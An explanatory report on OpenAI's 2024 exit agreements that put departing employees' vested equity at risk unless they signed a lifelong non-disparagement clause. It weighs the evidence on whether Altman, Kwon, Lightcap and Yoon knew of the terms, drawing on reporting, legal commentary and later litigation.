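# Did OpenAI's leaders know that departing employees' vested equity was under threat?

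## What did OpenAI's exit agreements require, and what could happen to vested equity?

Until May 2024, OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement that barred them indefinitely from criticising the company. The news site Vox reported the practice on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that he had not known about it. On 22 May, Vox published company documents that he and other executives had signed.

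### Pay in units

Equity is a share in a company. Technology companies often give it to staff alongside a salary. According to Business Insider, employees typically accept lower starting pay for the chance that their equity will one day be worth millions. Employees of a public company such as Google can sell their shares on any trading day. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange.

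Employees earn their equity over time, which is called vesting. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs the holding company for staff equity, has a standard four-year schedule. Nothing vests until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant does, and the rest vests in equal monthly portions over the next three years. Someone who leaves early loses the unvested part, which is normal. But Vox explained that technology workers tend to think of vested equity as theirs, and no more open to a clawback (the company taking it back) than salary already in the bank.

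OpenAI's equity took the form of Profit Participation Units, or PPUs, rather than ordinary stock. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, called PPUs essentially rights to future profits. On the first page of the holding-company agreement, OpenAI warned members that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. Yet many employees received more of their pay in PPUs than in salary, according to Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story.

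A holder who wanted cash therefore had to sell, but under section 7.2 of the agreement, members needed the company's consent to transfer any part of their interest. OpenAI also warns on its website that unauthorised sales may invalidate the equity. The remaining option was a tender offer, in which a private company arranges for holders to sell to chosen buyers. Under section 7.9, the holding company's manager, itself an OpenAI entity, sets each offer's date and price, decides how many units holders may sell, and chooses who may take part.

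An employee's equity can be worth millions of dollars. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 OpenAI arranged for the Japanese investor SoftBank to buy up to $1.6 billion of equity at $210 a share from roughly 400 current and former employees. That is an average of about $4 million each if SoftBank bought the full amount.

### The release in the hiring papers and the release on departure

New employees signed papers that set out the terms of their units. *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the relevant clause and Piper's explanation of it. A departing employee had 60 days to sign and deliver "a general release of claims", or the units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero". The clause covered vested units, since a separate clause dealt with unvested ones.

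In a general release, a departing employee ordinarily gives up the right to sue over anything that happened during the job. Someone who read the hiring papers closely could reasonably have expected to sign only that. Piper said that nobody she spoke to at OpenAI had given the line much thought. Section 7.5(c) of the holding-company agreement has the same 60-day rule, but adds that the release must be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI would decide what went into it.

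OpenAI (2024) drew up a set of exit papers for an employee who resigned that year. The first is a separation letter, in which OpenAI told the employee that anyone with vested units is "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The second is the release itself, which has 25 numbered paragraphs.

The exit agreement includes the expected waiver, in which the employee gives up claims for wrongful termination, discrimination, unpaid bonuses, retaliation and much else, but keeps the right to file charges with government agencies and take part in their investigations. The hiring papers had disclosed this part of the agreement.

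Paragraph 14 goes further by having the employee promise not to make "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party, in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. It makes no exception for true statements. It also has no end date, which is why Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, described the ban as lasting for the rest of the employee's life. She later said she thought a former employee could breach it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper is poor. The words about harm to reputation would give that person some defence, but probably one too weak to risk valuable equity on. The paragraph does make exceptions for court orders and for rights under the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law that protects workers who act together over their working conditions.

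Paragraph 10 requires the employee to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". Apart from some legal exceptions, the employee may discuss them only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a violation. The 2024 text is slightly narrower, covering the terms and the settlement amount, but a former employee could hardly have explained their silence without disclosing one of the terms.

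In return for these promises, the employee got nothing new. Under paragraph 1, the employee keeps the units that have already vested, and paragraph 2 confirms that OpenAI gives nothing else in exchange. OpenAI did not promise not to criticise the employee, as it would have in a mutual nondisparagement clause.

Former employees who signed could still lose their equity. Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI established that a former employee had broken the agreement, it could recover the units and its legal fees. Section 7.5(d) of the holding-company agreement also allowed the company to cancel the vested units of a member it had removed for cause, or because it had determined in good faith that the person's continued membership would materially harm its interests.

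### Seven days to sign

Some employees had far less than the hiring papers' 60 days to find a lawyer, because OpenAI's offer of a release could lapse much sooner. Paragraph 24 of the 2024 release made the agreement void unless the employee signed it within seven days. Vox, which reviewed hundreds of pages of leaked documents, found the seven-day limit in two cases. An employee who missed that deadline would still have needed a release to keep the units, and would have depended on OpenAI to offer another.

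Company representatives resisted requests for more time to sign. When one employee asked for an extra week in the spring of 2024, a representative replied by email: "The General Release and Separation Agreement requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, a representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Yet paragraph 9 of the release required employees to acknowledge that they had had a lawyer of their own choice or had decided to do without one.

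Most people signed. After one person refused and took legal advice, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units, according to Vox. It sent him new documents saying that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other chance to sell that the company might sponsor. Vox could not establish who had authorised this.

The two threats differed little in practice, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an engineer receives 10,000 units and resigns after exactly three years. On the standard schedule, 7,500 units have vested and the other 2,500 lapse. If buyers at the next tender offer pay $200 a unit, the vested units are worth $1.5 million.

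| Invented case: 7,500 vested units at $200 each | Units left | Cash from the next tender offer | Free to criticise OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer signs | 7,500 | Up to $1.5 million, if OpenAI lets the engineer sell | No |
| The engineer refuses and OpenAI cancels the units | 0 | Nothing | Yes |
| The engineer refuses and OpenAI bars the engineer from sales | 7,500 | Nothing | Yes |

In the last case, the engineer still owns the units. They would pay out if OpenAI distributed profits, and they might become saleable if the company relented or listed its shares. Until then, the engineer cannot turn them into cash. OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had not taken back anyone's vested equity. The freedom in the right-hand column has limits, because employees signed a confidentiality agreement when they joined, and it continues to protect the company's secrets whatever they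 do on leaving.

### How the terms came to light

People who signed the agreements could not talk about them, and for a long time everybody seems to have signed. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of no one who had refused before Daniel Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, left in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning systems about as capable as people across the board). He declined the exit agreement because he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, and believed he had lost his equity as a result, which he estimated at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He said publicly what he thought he had given up, before learning in late May that he still had it. The agreement's secrecy clause did not bind him because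 he had not signed.

The subject drew wider attention in mid-May, when two leaders of OpenAI's safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within hours of each other. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and observers wondered why former staff said so little. Piper published her explanation on 17 May. She had seen the exit agreement, and it forbade former staff to speak critically of the company. OpenAI had not replied to her before publication, but a spokesperson afterwards sent a statement that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources regarded that as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

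Both accounts can be true. If nearly everyone signs, a company rarely has reason to carry out its threat, so the lack of cancellations doesn't show how seriously employees took the threat.

### How unusual the terms were, and whether they would have held up

Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told her that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The other leading AI companies had no similar policy, Piper wrote, and TikTok was the only other major company where she found similar behaviour, although Skype had once faced criticism over something comparable. Nondisparagement clauses are common, as several people in the industry objected, but companies usually put them in the offer letter, where a candidate can weigh them before accepting, or pay severance for them. OpenAI asked for the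 promise when employees left, in exchange for letting them keep equity they had already earned. Mowshowitz pointed out that agreements of this kind are meant to stay hidden, so nobody can be sure how many other companies use them.

Mowshowitz also heard from a lawyer who drafts employment agreements and set out to defend OpenAI. The lawyer thought much of the arrangement was standard. In the lawyer's view, people who receive equity should expect to sign a nondisparagement clause, and those who accept an open-ended promise without legal advice have themselves to blame. But the lawyer did not think it fair to stretch a "release of claims" into a lifelong ban on criticism and forbid employees from even mentioning the ban. The lawyer also called the seven-day deadline highly unusual and unacceptable, and said twenty-one days would have been unremarkable because it leaves time to consult someone.

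*Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* makes the fullest argument that a court would not have enforced the agreement, though the lawyer who wrote it cautioned that they were not licensed in California and had not seen the contracts. The argument relies on two general principles of contract law. First, a contract needs a "meeting of the minds", meaning that both sides must have agreed to the same thing, and an employee who agreed to sign a general release had agreed to waive claims, not to stay silent for life. Second, a contract needs consideration, meaning that each side must give something in exchange. An employer can often impose new terms on current staff because continued employment counts as consideration. On this argument, vested units do not count, because the employee already has a right to them.

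The lawyer saw two possible defenses for OpenAI. First, OpenAI might have added a new benefit to the deal, such as a nondisparagement promise of its own, but the 2024 release contains no such promise. Second, the earlier contracts might have defined "general release" more broadly than usual. Section 7.5(c) of the holding-company agreement describes a release of claims about matters up to the date of departure, which is the ordinary meaning and helps the employee. But the requirement that the release be acceptable to the company helps OpenAI, which could have used it to reject a plain waiver drafted by the employee's own lawyer.

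OpenAI could also have argued that its staff never owned their units outright, because the condition had been in the papers from the start, so letting them keep the units was a real benefit. This argument is reasonably strong for the waiver of claims, which the hiring papers mentioned, but much weaker for the ban on criticism, which they did not mention. An employee who wanted to test it would have had to go to arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser would ordinarily pay the winner's legal fees under paragraph 20.

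## What did Altman and Kwon say they knew, and what had each executive signed?

Altman responded to the first Vox report in a post on X on Saturday 18 May 2024, a little more than a day after the report appeared. OpenAI at first added nothing to the post. Tanya Takahashi, a spokesperson, told IT Brew for *Sam Altman ‘genuinely embarrassed’ by OpenAI’s ultra-restrictive NDAs* (2024) that it was the extent of the company's statement.

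### Altman's post

Altman began by writing that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people refused to sign a separation or nondisparagement agreement. Vox reported no cancellations. But Altman's claim does not cover OpenAI's other threat, to bar former employees from selling their equity.

He then conceded that the company's earlier exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", and said it should never have been in any document or communication. But the provision also appeared outside the exit papers. In the separation letter, OpenAI cited section 4 of the employee's Unit Grant Agreements, the contracts under which staff receive their units, as the basis for the 60-day condition, and the holding-company agreement has the same condition. New exit papers alone would therefore have left the condition in force.

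The sentence that caused the dispute was "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Altman did not spell out in the post what "this" covered. The words come just after the admission about the provision, and Vox took him to mean that he had not known OpenAI had any provision threatening equity. But "happening" better suits the practice of telling departing staff that they would lose their units than a clause in a contract. If Altman was denying that he knew of the clause, a document containing it and his signature bears directly on the denial. But he could have known about the clause all along without knowing how staff were using it.

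Altman also wrote "this is on me", and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. He accepted blame for not knowing about the threat, which is a lesser fault than approving it.

Altman also wrote that the team had been fixing the standard exit paperwork over the past month or so, which puts the start around mid-April. He invited any former employee worried about an old agreement they had signed to contact him. The spokesperson who sent Piper a statement after her article appeared had not mentioned the revision.

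### Kwon's message to staff

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised in a message to employees leaked to Vox. He acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019. He wrote that the team "did catch this ~month ago" and took the blame for how long it had gone on before then.

The word "catch" implies a mistake that nobody had noticed, but in the passage Vox quoted, Kwon did not say when he learned of the provision or who was on the team that caught it.

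The 2019 date fits one early employee's recollection. Jeremy Schlatter worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still only a nonprofit and he had no equity. In a comment Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, Schlatter recalled that the nondisparagement agreement he signed on leaving had no language about taking equity away. He understood the threat to equity to apply only to people employed after 2019.

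### Who signed which document

On 22 May, Vox published a selection of the company's papers. Four people's signatures matter, and they are on three different documents.

Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed the separation letter. Kwon signed below her as general counsel, on behalf of OpenAI GP, LLC. Yoon had left the company by the time Vox published. Most of the letter deals with final pay, expense reports, office key cards and health insurance, but one sentence states the 60-day condition in plain English.

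In a less readable sentence, the letter that Kwon countersigned declares the employee a "Withdrawn Member" and the departure a "Withdrawal Event". These terms come from the holding-company agreement, under which a withdrawal event starts the 60-day period. The letter therefore started that period as well as reminding employees of the deadline. It does not mention a ban on criticism, so an employee who had only the letter would have expected an ordinary release.

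Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the exit agreement itself, which contains the whole bargain in which departing employees keep their units in exchange for silence. Under paragraph 12, a former employee also needs the chief operating officer's written consent to use or disclose the company's confidential information.

Altman signed the holding-company documents on 10 April 2023 as chief executive of OpenAI, and all three signatures on the signature page are his. Piper found the documents through the former employee whom OpenAI had threatened to exclude from sales, because the company had cited them as its authority to do so. She read them and confirmed that they seemed to give OpenAI wide powers over equity.

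The holding company already existed when Altman signed these papers, although Vox called them incorporation documents. The 2023 text is an "amended and restated" agreement, meaning it replaced an earlier one, and OpenAI listed two former names for the company in the 2024 separation letter. If Kwon's date of 2019 is right, the threat to vested units had existed for about four years when Altman signed.

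| Document | Signed by | What the employee must do to keep vested units |
|---|---|---|
| Holding-company agreement, 10 April 2023 | Altman | Sign a general release of claims within 60 days of leaving |
| Separation letter, 2024 | Yoon and Kwon | Sign a release of claims within 60 days |
| Exit agreement, 2024 | Lightcap | Waive claims, keep the terms secret and never disparage OpenAI |

### What Altman's document allowed

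The holding-company agreement gave OpenAI several separate powers over a former employee's equity:

- It could cancel the units of anyone who missed the 60-day deadline. Under section 7.5(c), which comes about fifty pages into the agreement, the cancellation took effect from the day of departure, and the person had to return any distributions that no longer fitted the reduced holding. OpenAI itself decided whether someone had signed properly.
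- It could reduce a terminated employee's vested units to zero. Vox quoted a clause that left this to the company's "sole and absolute discretion". Section 7.5(d) does require cause or a good-faith finding of material harm, but OpenAI was the judge of both. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, later wrote that "cause" included a breach of confidentiality.
- It could decide who sold, whether privately or in a tender offer.
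- It could buy a former employee out. CNBC, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported a clause that let the company redeem the interest of any "assignee" at any time for its fair market value in cash. Section 7.4 turns every departing member into an assignee. Former employees told CNBC that they had reported the fair market value of each new grant to the tax authorities as $0, and had asked OpenAI whether they could lose their units for nothing. The company said it had never required a repurchase at that price.

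Section 7.5(c) calls for a release of claims but does not mention nondisparagement, which appears only in the exit agreement. Altman therefore signed a document that put vested units at risk, while Lightcap signed the one that made a promise not to criticise one of the conditions for keeping them.

Some of the coverage lost this distinction. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the documents "suggest Altman did know", whereas Vox had written that they complicated the executives' claim not to have known. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) describes Kwon as having signed separation agreements "with the NDA language", but in the papers that Vox described on 22 May, he signed the letter, and the language is in the release. In a statement that June, Kokotajlo wrote of leaders who had "signed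 off on these policies" and claimed not to have known about them. Signing off on a policy means approving it, which would be stronger evidence of knowledge than a signature on a contract.

### When OpenAI noticed the problem

Kwon's "~month ago" and Altman's "past month or so" both point to mid or late April 2024. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI says it noticed the problem in February and began updating its papers in April. Both accounts could be true if somebody spotted the provision in February and the redrafting began two months later. But Kwon said that OpenAI caught the problem, not that it began redrafting, about a month before his message.

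On either account, OpenAI kept using the old terms after noticing them. Mowshowitz points to exit papers from 29 April 2024, signed by Lightcap and made public by Piper, that still contained the lifelong ban on criticism and the clause that kept the ban secret. OpenAI presented the papers as the standard release that everyone signs. If the team noticed the provision in the second half of April, the company was perhaps a week or two late in replacing a template, which is easy to excuse. If it noticed in February, at least two months had passed, which Mowshowitz argues was more than enough time to stop pressing people to sign, even if the lawyers had not finished the new text.

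Kokotajlo left in the same weeks, by 18 April according to Mowshowitz. Kokotajlo wrote that he had told OpenAI he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical, and that the company accepted his decision. So at least one person at OpenAI had heard his objection at about the time that, by Kwon's account, the team caught the provision. In the statements Vox published, neither Kwon nor Altman connected the two events.

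| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The provision threatening vested equity comes into use, according to Kwon |
| 10 April 2023 | Altman signs the holding-company documents |
| February 2024 | OpenAI notices the problem, in Mowshowitz's account of the company's position |
| By 18 April 2024 | Kokotajlo leaves, having refused to sign on ethical grounds |
| Mid or late April 2024 | The team catches the provision, according to Kwon, and work on new exit papers begins, according to Altman |
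| 29 April 2024 | Exit papers signed by Lightcap still contain the old terms |
| 17 May 2024 | Vox publishes its first report |
| 18 May 2024 | Altman posts his apology and says he did not know |
| 22 May 2024 | Vox publishes the signed documents and Kwon's message to staff, and OpenAI tells employees that it is changing its departure process |

### The questions OpenAI left open

Before publishing the documents, Vox asked OpenAI whether the clauses had got into the holding-company papers without Altman's knowledge and, if so, how. Kwon replied in a statement that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused "great people who have worked hard for us". He said it had been working to fix the problem as quickly as possible and would work even harder to be better. He did not explain where the clauses had come from.

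Vox also asked whether Altman's public denial contradicted the clauses in a document he had signed. OpenAI did not respond to that question.

Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used, or planned to use, exclusion from tender offers against former employees. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. That would reassure someone who had left for a competitor, but it gave no definite assurance to someone who had refused to sign the exit agreement, which was the case Vox had uncovered.

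Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered staff questions about the agreements at the regular weekly meeting on 22 May. It does not report what any of them said about his own signature. In early June, an employee who had just resigned wrote in an internal Slack channel that "after fully hearing leadership's responses" their trust in the company's leaders was completely broken, according to a message seen by CNBC.

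## Do the signatures show that the executives knew?

Signing a document doesn't show that the signer read it. Courts ordinarily hold people to contracts they signed without reading, so the four OpenAI executives are answerable for these papers regardless of what they knew. But Altman's denial was about what he knew, and there were several separate facts he could have known.

An executive could easily have known one of these things without knowing the others: that OpenAI's papers allowed it to cancel vested units, that staff were using that power to make departing employees sign a release, and that the release contained a lifelong ban on criticism. For example, a chief executive who had read the holding-company agreement might have thought the cancellation clause was a formality. A personnel officer might have sent out the warning for years without opening the release it referred to.

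The table shows what each signer would have learned from reading their own document. They could have learned the rest from colleagues or departing employees.

| Signer and document | OpenAI could cancel vested units | Staff were using this as a threat | The release banned criticism for life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, holding-company agreement | Yes | No | No |
| Yoon and Kwon, separation letter | Yes | Yes, because the letter itself gives the warning | No |
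| Lightcap, exit agreement | Yes, because keeping the units is what the employee gets for signing | Partly, from the seven-day limit | Yes |

### The case that they knew

In late May 2024, soon after Vox published the papers, Mowshowitz set out the case that the executives knew. He wrote that the evidence strongly suggested Altman's denial on X was "not consistently candid", the phrase OpenAI's board had used when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. When Mowshowitz wrote, the post already carried a community note, a correction or piece of context that X users write and other users rate. The note shows that readers doubted the denial, but they didn't need inside knowledge to write or rate it.

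Mowshowitz's main argument is that lawyers would consult even executives who never read what they sign before adding a clause that lets a company cancel equity its staff have already earned. Lawyers add plenty of routine language without asking the client, but he argued that such a clause is not routine. The employment lawyer who told Piper that the threat was "egregious and unusual" supports that premise.

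If Kwon was right that the provision dates from 2019, Mowshowitz's argument points more to a conversation that year, shortly before or after Altman became chief executive, than to the 2023 signature. Lawyers would most naturally have asked about an unusual term when they first wrote it. By April 2023, they were carrying an existing term into a replacement agreement and had less reason to mention it. A 2019 provision would be about as old as the equity itself. In its answer to a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that the holding company was formed in September 2018 and that Altman became chief executive in early 2019. The company announced its profit-making arm, which gave employees a claim on future profits, that March.

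The argument is stronger against Kwon, who signed the separation letter as general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. In that job, he was either the person other lawyers would have consulted about the clause or the person who should have raised it with Altman. This is an inference from his job, and it would not hold for decisions made before he took it.

The wording of the letter is also evidence that Kwon and Yoon knew. Anyone who read its sentence about the 60-day condition knew that the units were at risk and that OpenAI was telling people so. Kwon and Yoon might have signed the letter without reading it, or let an assistant apply their signatures, but this is less likely because the letter was short and dealt with matters that Yoon's department handled every time somebody left. They probably also knew about the ban on criticism, given their jobs, but their signatures are weaker evidence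 of this because the letter does not mention the ban.

Kwon's position also differs from Altman's because, in the message Vox quoted, Kwon did not deny having known. But if he read the letter when he signed it, his statement that the team had only recently caught the provision was misleading.

Lightcap's signature is the only one directly relevant to the ban. The exit agreement was the company's standard form, so he presumably signed it for many departing employees. He would have had many more chances to notice what he was signing than Altman had with a single agreement, although repetition can also make signing more mechanical.

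Mowshowitz also relied on what OpenAI did after it noticed the problem. Lightcap was still signing the old terms on 29 April 2024, and Mowshowitz argued that the company stopped only after Piper's report. This is good evidence of what people at OpenAI were willing to tolerate in spring 2024, but weaker evidence of what they knew in earlier years. People who discover a shocking mistake usually stop making it at once, so the delay suggests that the practice did not shock them, perhaps because it was familiar. But a slow legal department would have caused the same delay, and it is unclear whether whoever spotted the provision told Lightcap before he signed the April papers.

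Two other facts show that somebody at OpenAI understood the terms, but they don't show who it was. When the company threatened to keep one former employee out of tender offers, it cited the holding-company documents, so somebody must have searched them for powers to use against him. When OpenAI later released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, it made an exception for people whose clauses were mutual, which implies that it had agreed to some mutual clauses. The standard form didn't include a promise by the company not to criticise the employee, so someone at OpenAI must have negotiated over the ban and known about it.

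Mowshowitz's article also contains a blunter argument, which one of his readers took to be a quotation from someone called Neel. According to this argument, OpenAI paid departing employees nothing for promising not to criticise it, and Altman cannot have believed that they had all signed for nothing, so he must have known that the company was threatening them.

The argument would be strong if Altman knew that there was a ban, that nearly everyone accepted it and that OpenAI gave nothing in return. His post suggests that he knew about the ban by 18 May, because he promised not to take equity from people who "don't agree to a non-disparagement agreement". But he could have assumed that OpenAI paid severance in return for signing, as other companies often do, or not thought about how many people signed. In that case, the argument shows only that he should have asked, which he had already admitted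 when he wrote "and i should have".

Mowshowitz suggested that if former employees had been free to speak in November 2023, they might have backed up the board's complaints about Altman, and his dismissal might have lasted. Altman therefore had something to gain from their silence, but this doesn't show that he knew about the clause, because he would have gained just as much without knowing.

### The case that they did not know

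Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, and they rely on the lawyers to tell them what matters. The agreement Altman signed on 10 April 2023 fits that description. The 60-day condition comes about fifty pages into it, and Altman signed it during a corporate reorganisation. According to OpenAI's answer to Musk, the company formed OpenAI Global on 28 December 2022, converted its original profit-making arm into a different kind of company on 23 January 2023, formed Aestas Management Company on 10 February and formed OpenAI Holdings on 17 March. Altman signed the holding-company agreement less than four weeks later, and it was probably one of many papers put in front of him that spring.

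The employees' behaviour makes it more believable that Altman signed for the company without noticing the threat to vested equity. They had millions of dollars at stake, and equity was most of the pay for many of them, so they had more reason than he did to read its terms. Yet nobody Piper spoke to had given the equivalent line in the hiring papers much thought.

A chief executive might be expected to ask for at least a summary of an agreement that set the terms on which OpenAI's staff held their equity. But a summary of such a long document might well have left out a condition about signing a release, especially if the lawyers thought of it as existing language.

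A second defence is that Altman could have read every page without learning about the ban on criticism. The agreement requires only a general release of claims, which an executive could reasonably have taken to mean a routine waiver.

This defence clears Altman of having approved the ban only if he read the clause under which people could lose their vested units, so he cannot also claim that he did not read the agreement. If he read the clause and remembered it, he knew that OpenAI's papers contained such a provision, and his denial is true only if "this" meant the way staff were using it.

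OpenAI's record of never cancelling anyone's units helps Altman most on the question of whether he knew about the threat. Cancelling an employee's equity might well have needed approval from the top, and it might have led to a lawsuit or a complaint that reached him. If nearly everyone gives in to the threat, neither happens. Personnel staff send a letter, the employee signs, and no one has any reason to tell the chief executive. The first person known to have refused was Kokotajlo, who didn't leave until April 2024. This explains how Altman could have missed the practice for years, but the record would be the same if he had known about it and been content to let it work.

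Mowshowitz quoted Paul Crowley, who relayed another argument he had heard in Altman's defence. According to this argument, Altman cannot have known, because the contracts were so bad that they were almost certain to become public and cause an outcry, and he is too smart and strategic to have set himself up for that on purpose.

Mowshowitz replied that he now gives very little weight to arguments that a clever person would not have done something because it would have been stupid, and that such arguments had misled him too often. He also doubted that it was stupid, since most companies with agreements like these never have them exposed, and a reputation for punishing critics can help a company because people avoid crossing it without being told. He thought the strategy might have kept working if Kokotajlo had signed. By Kwon's dating, it had worked for about five years, which is a long time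 if it was bound to come out.

Crowley's argument is stronger when applied to the denial itself. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post, in which Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He wrote this a day after Piper had reported seeing the exit agreement, so he knew people were showing her documents. If he remembered signing an agreement that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity, he was taking an obvious risk. Vox published his signature four days later. The post is easier to explain if he had forgotten the clause or never noticed it. Still, people under pressure often make denials that documents later disprove, and Mowshowitz's warning about clever people applies here too.

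All of these defences work better for Altman than for his colleagues. Kwon and Yoon signed a letter that gives the warning in plain words. Lightcap signed a 25-paragraph agreement rather than a long corporate charter. If he had read as far as the ban on criticism in paragraph 14, he could not have taken it for a simple waiver.

### Todor Markov's declaration

In April 2025, Todor Markov, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to its rival Anthropic, accused Altman of lying about what he knew. He did so in a three-page declaration meant for a court, which accompanied a brief from twelve former employees. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Markov as saying that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the agreements and how involved he was in them. Markov argued that Altman was therefore probably lying to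 employees about other important matters too. OpenAI did not comment directly on what the filing said about Altman.

On whether Altman knew about the clause, Markov's declaration appears to rest on documents that were already public. Futurism reports that Altman told staff at an all-hands meeting that he had not known about the clause, and that Vox then published papers with his signature. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes Markov as saying that "this course of events led me to believe" that Altman had lied, a conclusion he drew from the signature. In these accounts, Markov does not describe a conversation in which Altman discussed the clause, or a message in which someone told Altman about it.

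The declaration adds that Altman made his denial to employees in person as well as on X. Whether the denial was false still depends on the April 2023 agreement, which cannot show that Altman knew about the lifetime nondisparagement agreements that Markov complained of. Futurism does not make this distinction when it reports that Altman had signed off on the clause that made people give up their right to criticise the company.

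Markov had conflicting interests. He worked for a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. There is no obvious reason to doubt that he believed what he wrote.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the former employees' brief. She was deciding whether to throw out parts of Musk's case before trial, which is a question of law. She wrote in a footnote that the brief contained "factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. She made no finding about whether Markov was right.

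### The New Yorker investigation and the trial

In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that made Altman's honesty a public issue again. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, described it as an 18,000-word history of OpenAI as it relates to Altman's trustworthiness. Farrow and Marantz had reviewed memos that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent to fellow board members in the autumn of 2023. One memo begins with a list of patterns in Altman's behaviour, and the first item is "Lying". Sutskever alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and had deceived them about safety procedures. These accusations make it easier to believe that Altman would deny something he knew, but they do not show that he had read a particular clause.

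One episode in the investigation is closer to the dispute over the signature. As recently as 2021, a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission listed Altman as chairman of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he had once run, although Y Combinator had earlier said that he no longer held any formal position there. Altman said he did not know about this until much later. He may pay little attention to official paperwork, even when it concerns him, but critics could equally see this as another time he claimed not to know about an awkward document.

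Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland that same month. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used their cross-examination of Altman in May to attack his credibility, and cited testimony from Sutskever, the former chief technology officer Mira Murati and the former director Helen Toner. Tech Brew reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Molo also suggested that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by saying that he had no equity in OpenAI. When Molo tried to bring up the New Yorker article, the judge stopped him. These challenges concerned Altman's honesty in general, and none bears directly on what he knew about the exit agreements.

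Musk's written complaint had come closer to the subject by mentioning letters in which US senators questioned Altman about several matters, including what the complaint called "illegal attempts to muzzle employee-whistleblowers". In its answer, OpenAI referred the court to the letters for their contents and denied the rest of the paragraph. It responded in much the same way throughout the document, and its reply to this paragraph did not say who had known what.

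The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal. The jurors decided the case on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, so they did not have to decide whether Altman had told the truth about the exit agreements or anything else.

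## What did OpenAI change, and what control over equity did it keep?

In his post of 18 May 2024, Altman first offered to fix the old agreements of former employees who contacted him. People who feared retaliation would have had to identify themselves to the chief executive, even though OpenAI already knew who had signed.

OpenAI changed its approach on 22 May, the day Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions from staff. It told Vox that it was "identifying and reaching out to former employees who signed a standard exit agreement". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company sent them a message the next day.

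### What OpenAI promised in May 2024

Between them, the statement of 22 May and the message to former employees contained four promises:

- OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not the person had signed the exit agreement.
- It would remove the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers.
- It would release former employees from existing promises not to criticise it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".
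- It would not enforce non-solicitation terms, which typically stop people from recruiting their former colleagues.

Former employees described the promise about non-solicitation in comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The public statement did not include the promise.

OpenAI did not explain the exception for mutual clauses, but the exception has some logic. In a mutual agreement, each side makes its promise in exchange for the other's, so releasing only the employee would leave the company bound with nothing in return. The exception probably affected few people. Piper wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post that it covered Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found that company. Hilton guessed that it covered the original Anthropic group and perhaps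 a few other senior people. These were also the former colleagues best placed to know what Altman and the other executives had discussed.

### Whether the promises were binding

Mowshowitz doubted that the message had legal force, because the former employees had given nothing in exchange for it. He was also unsure whether its sender had the authority to waive the terms.

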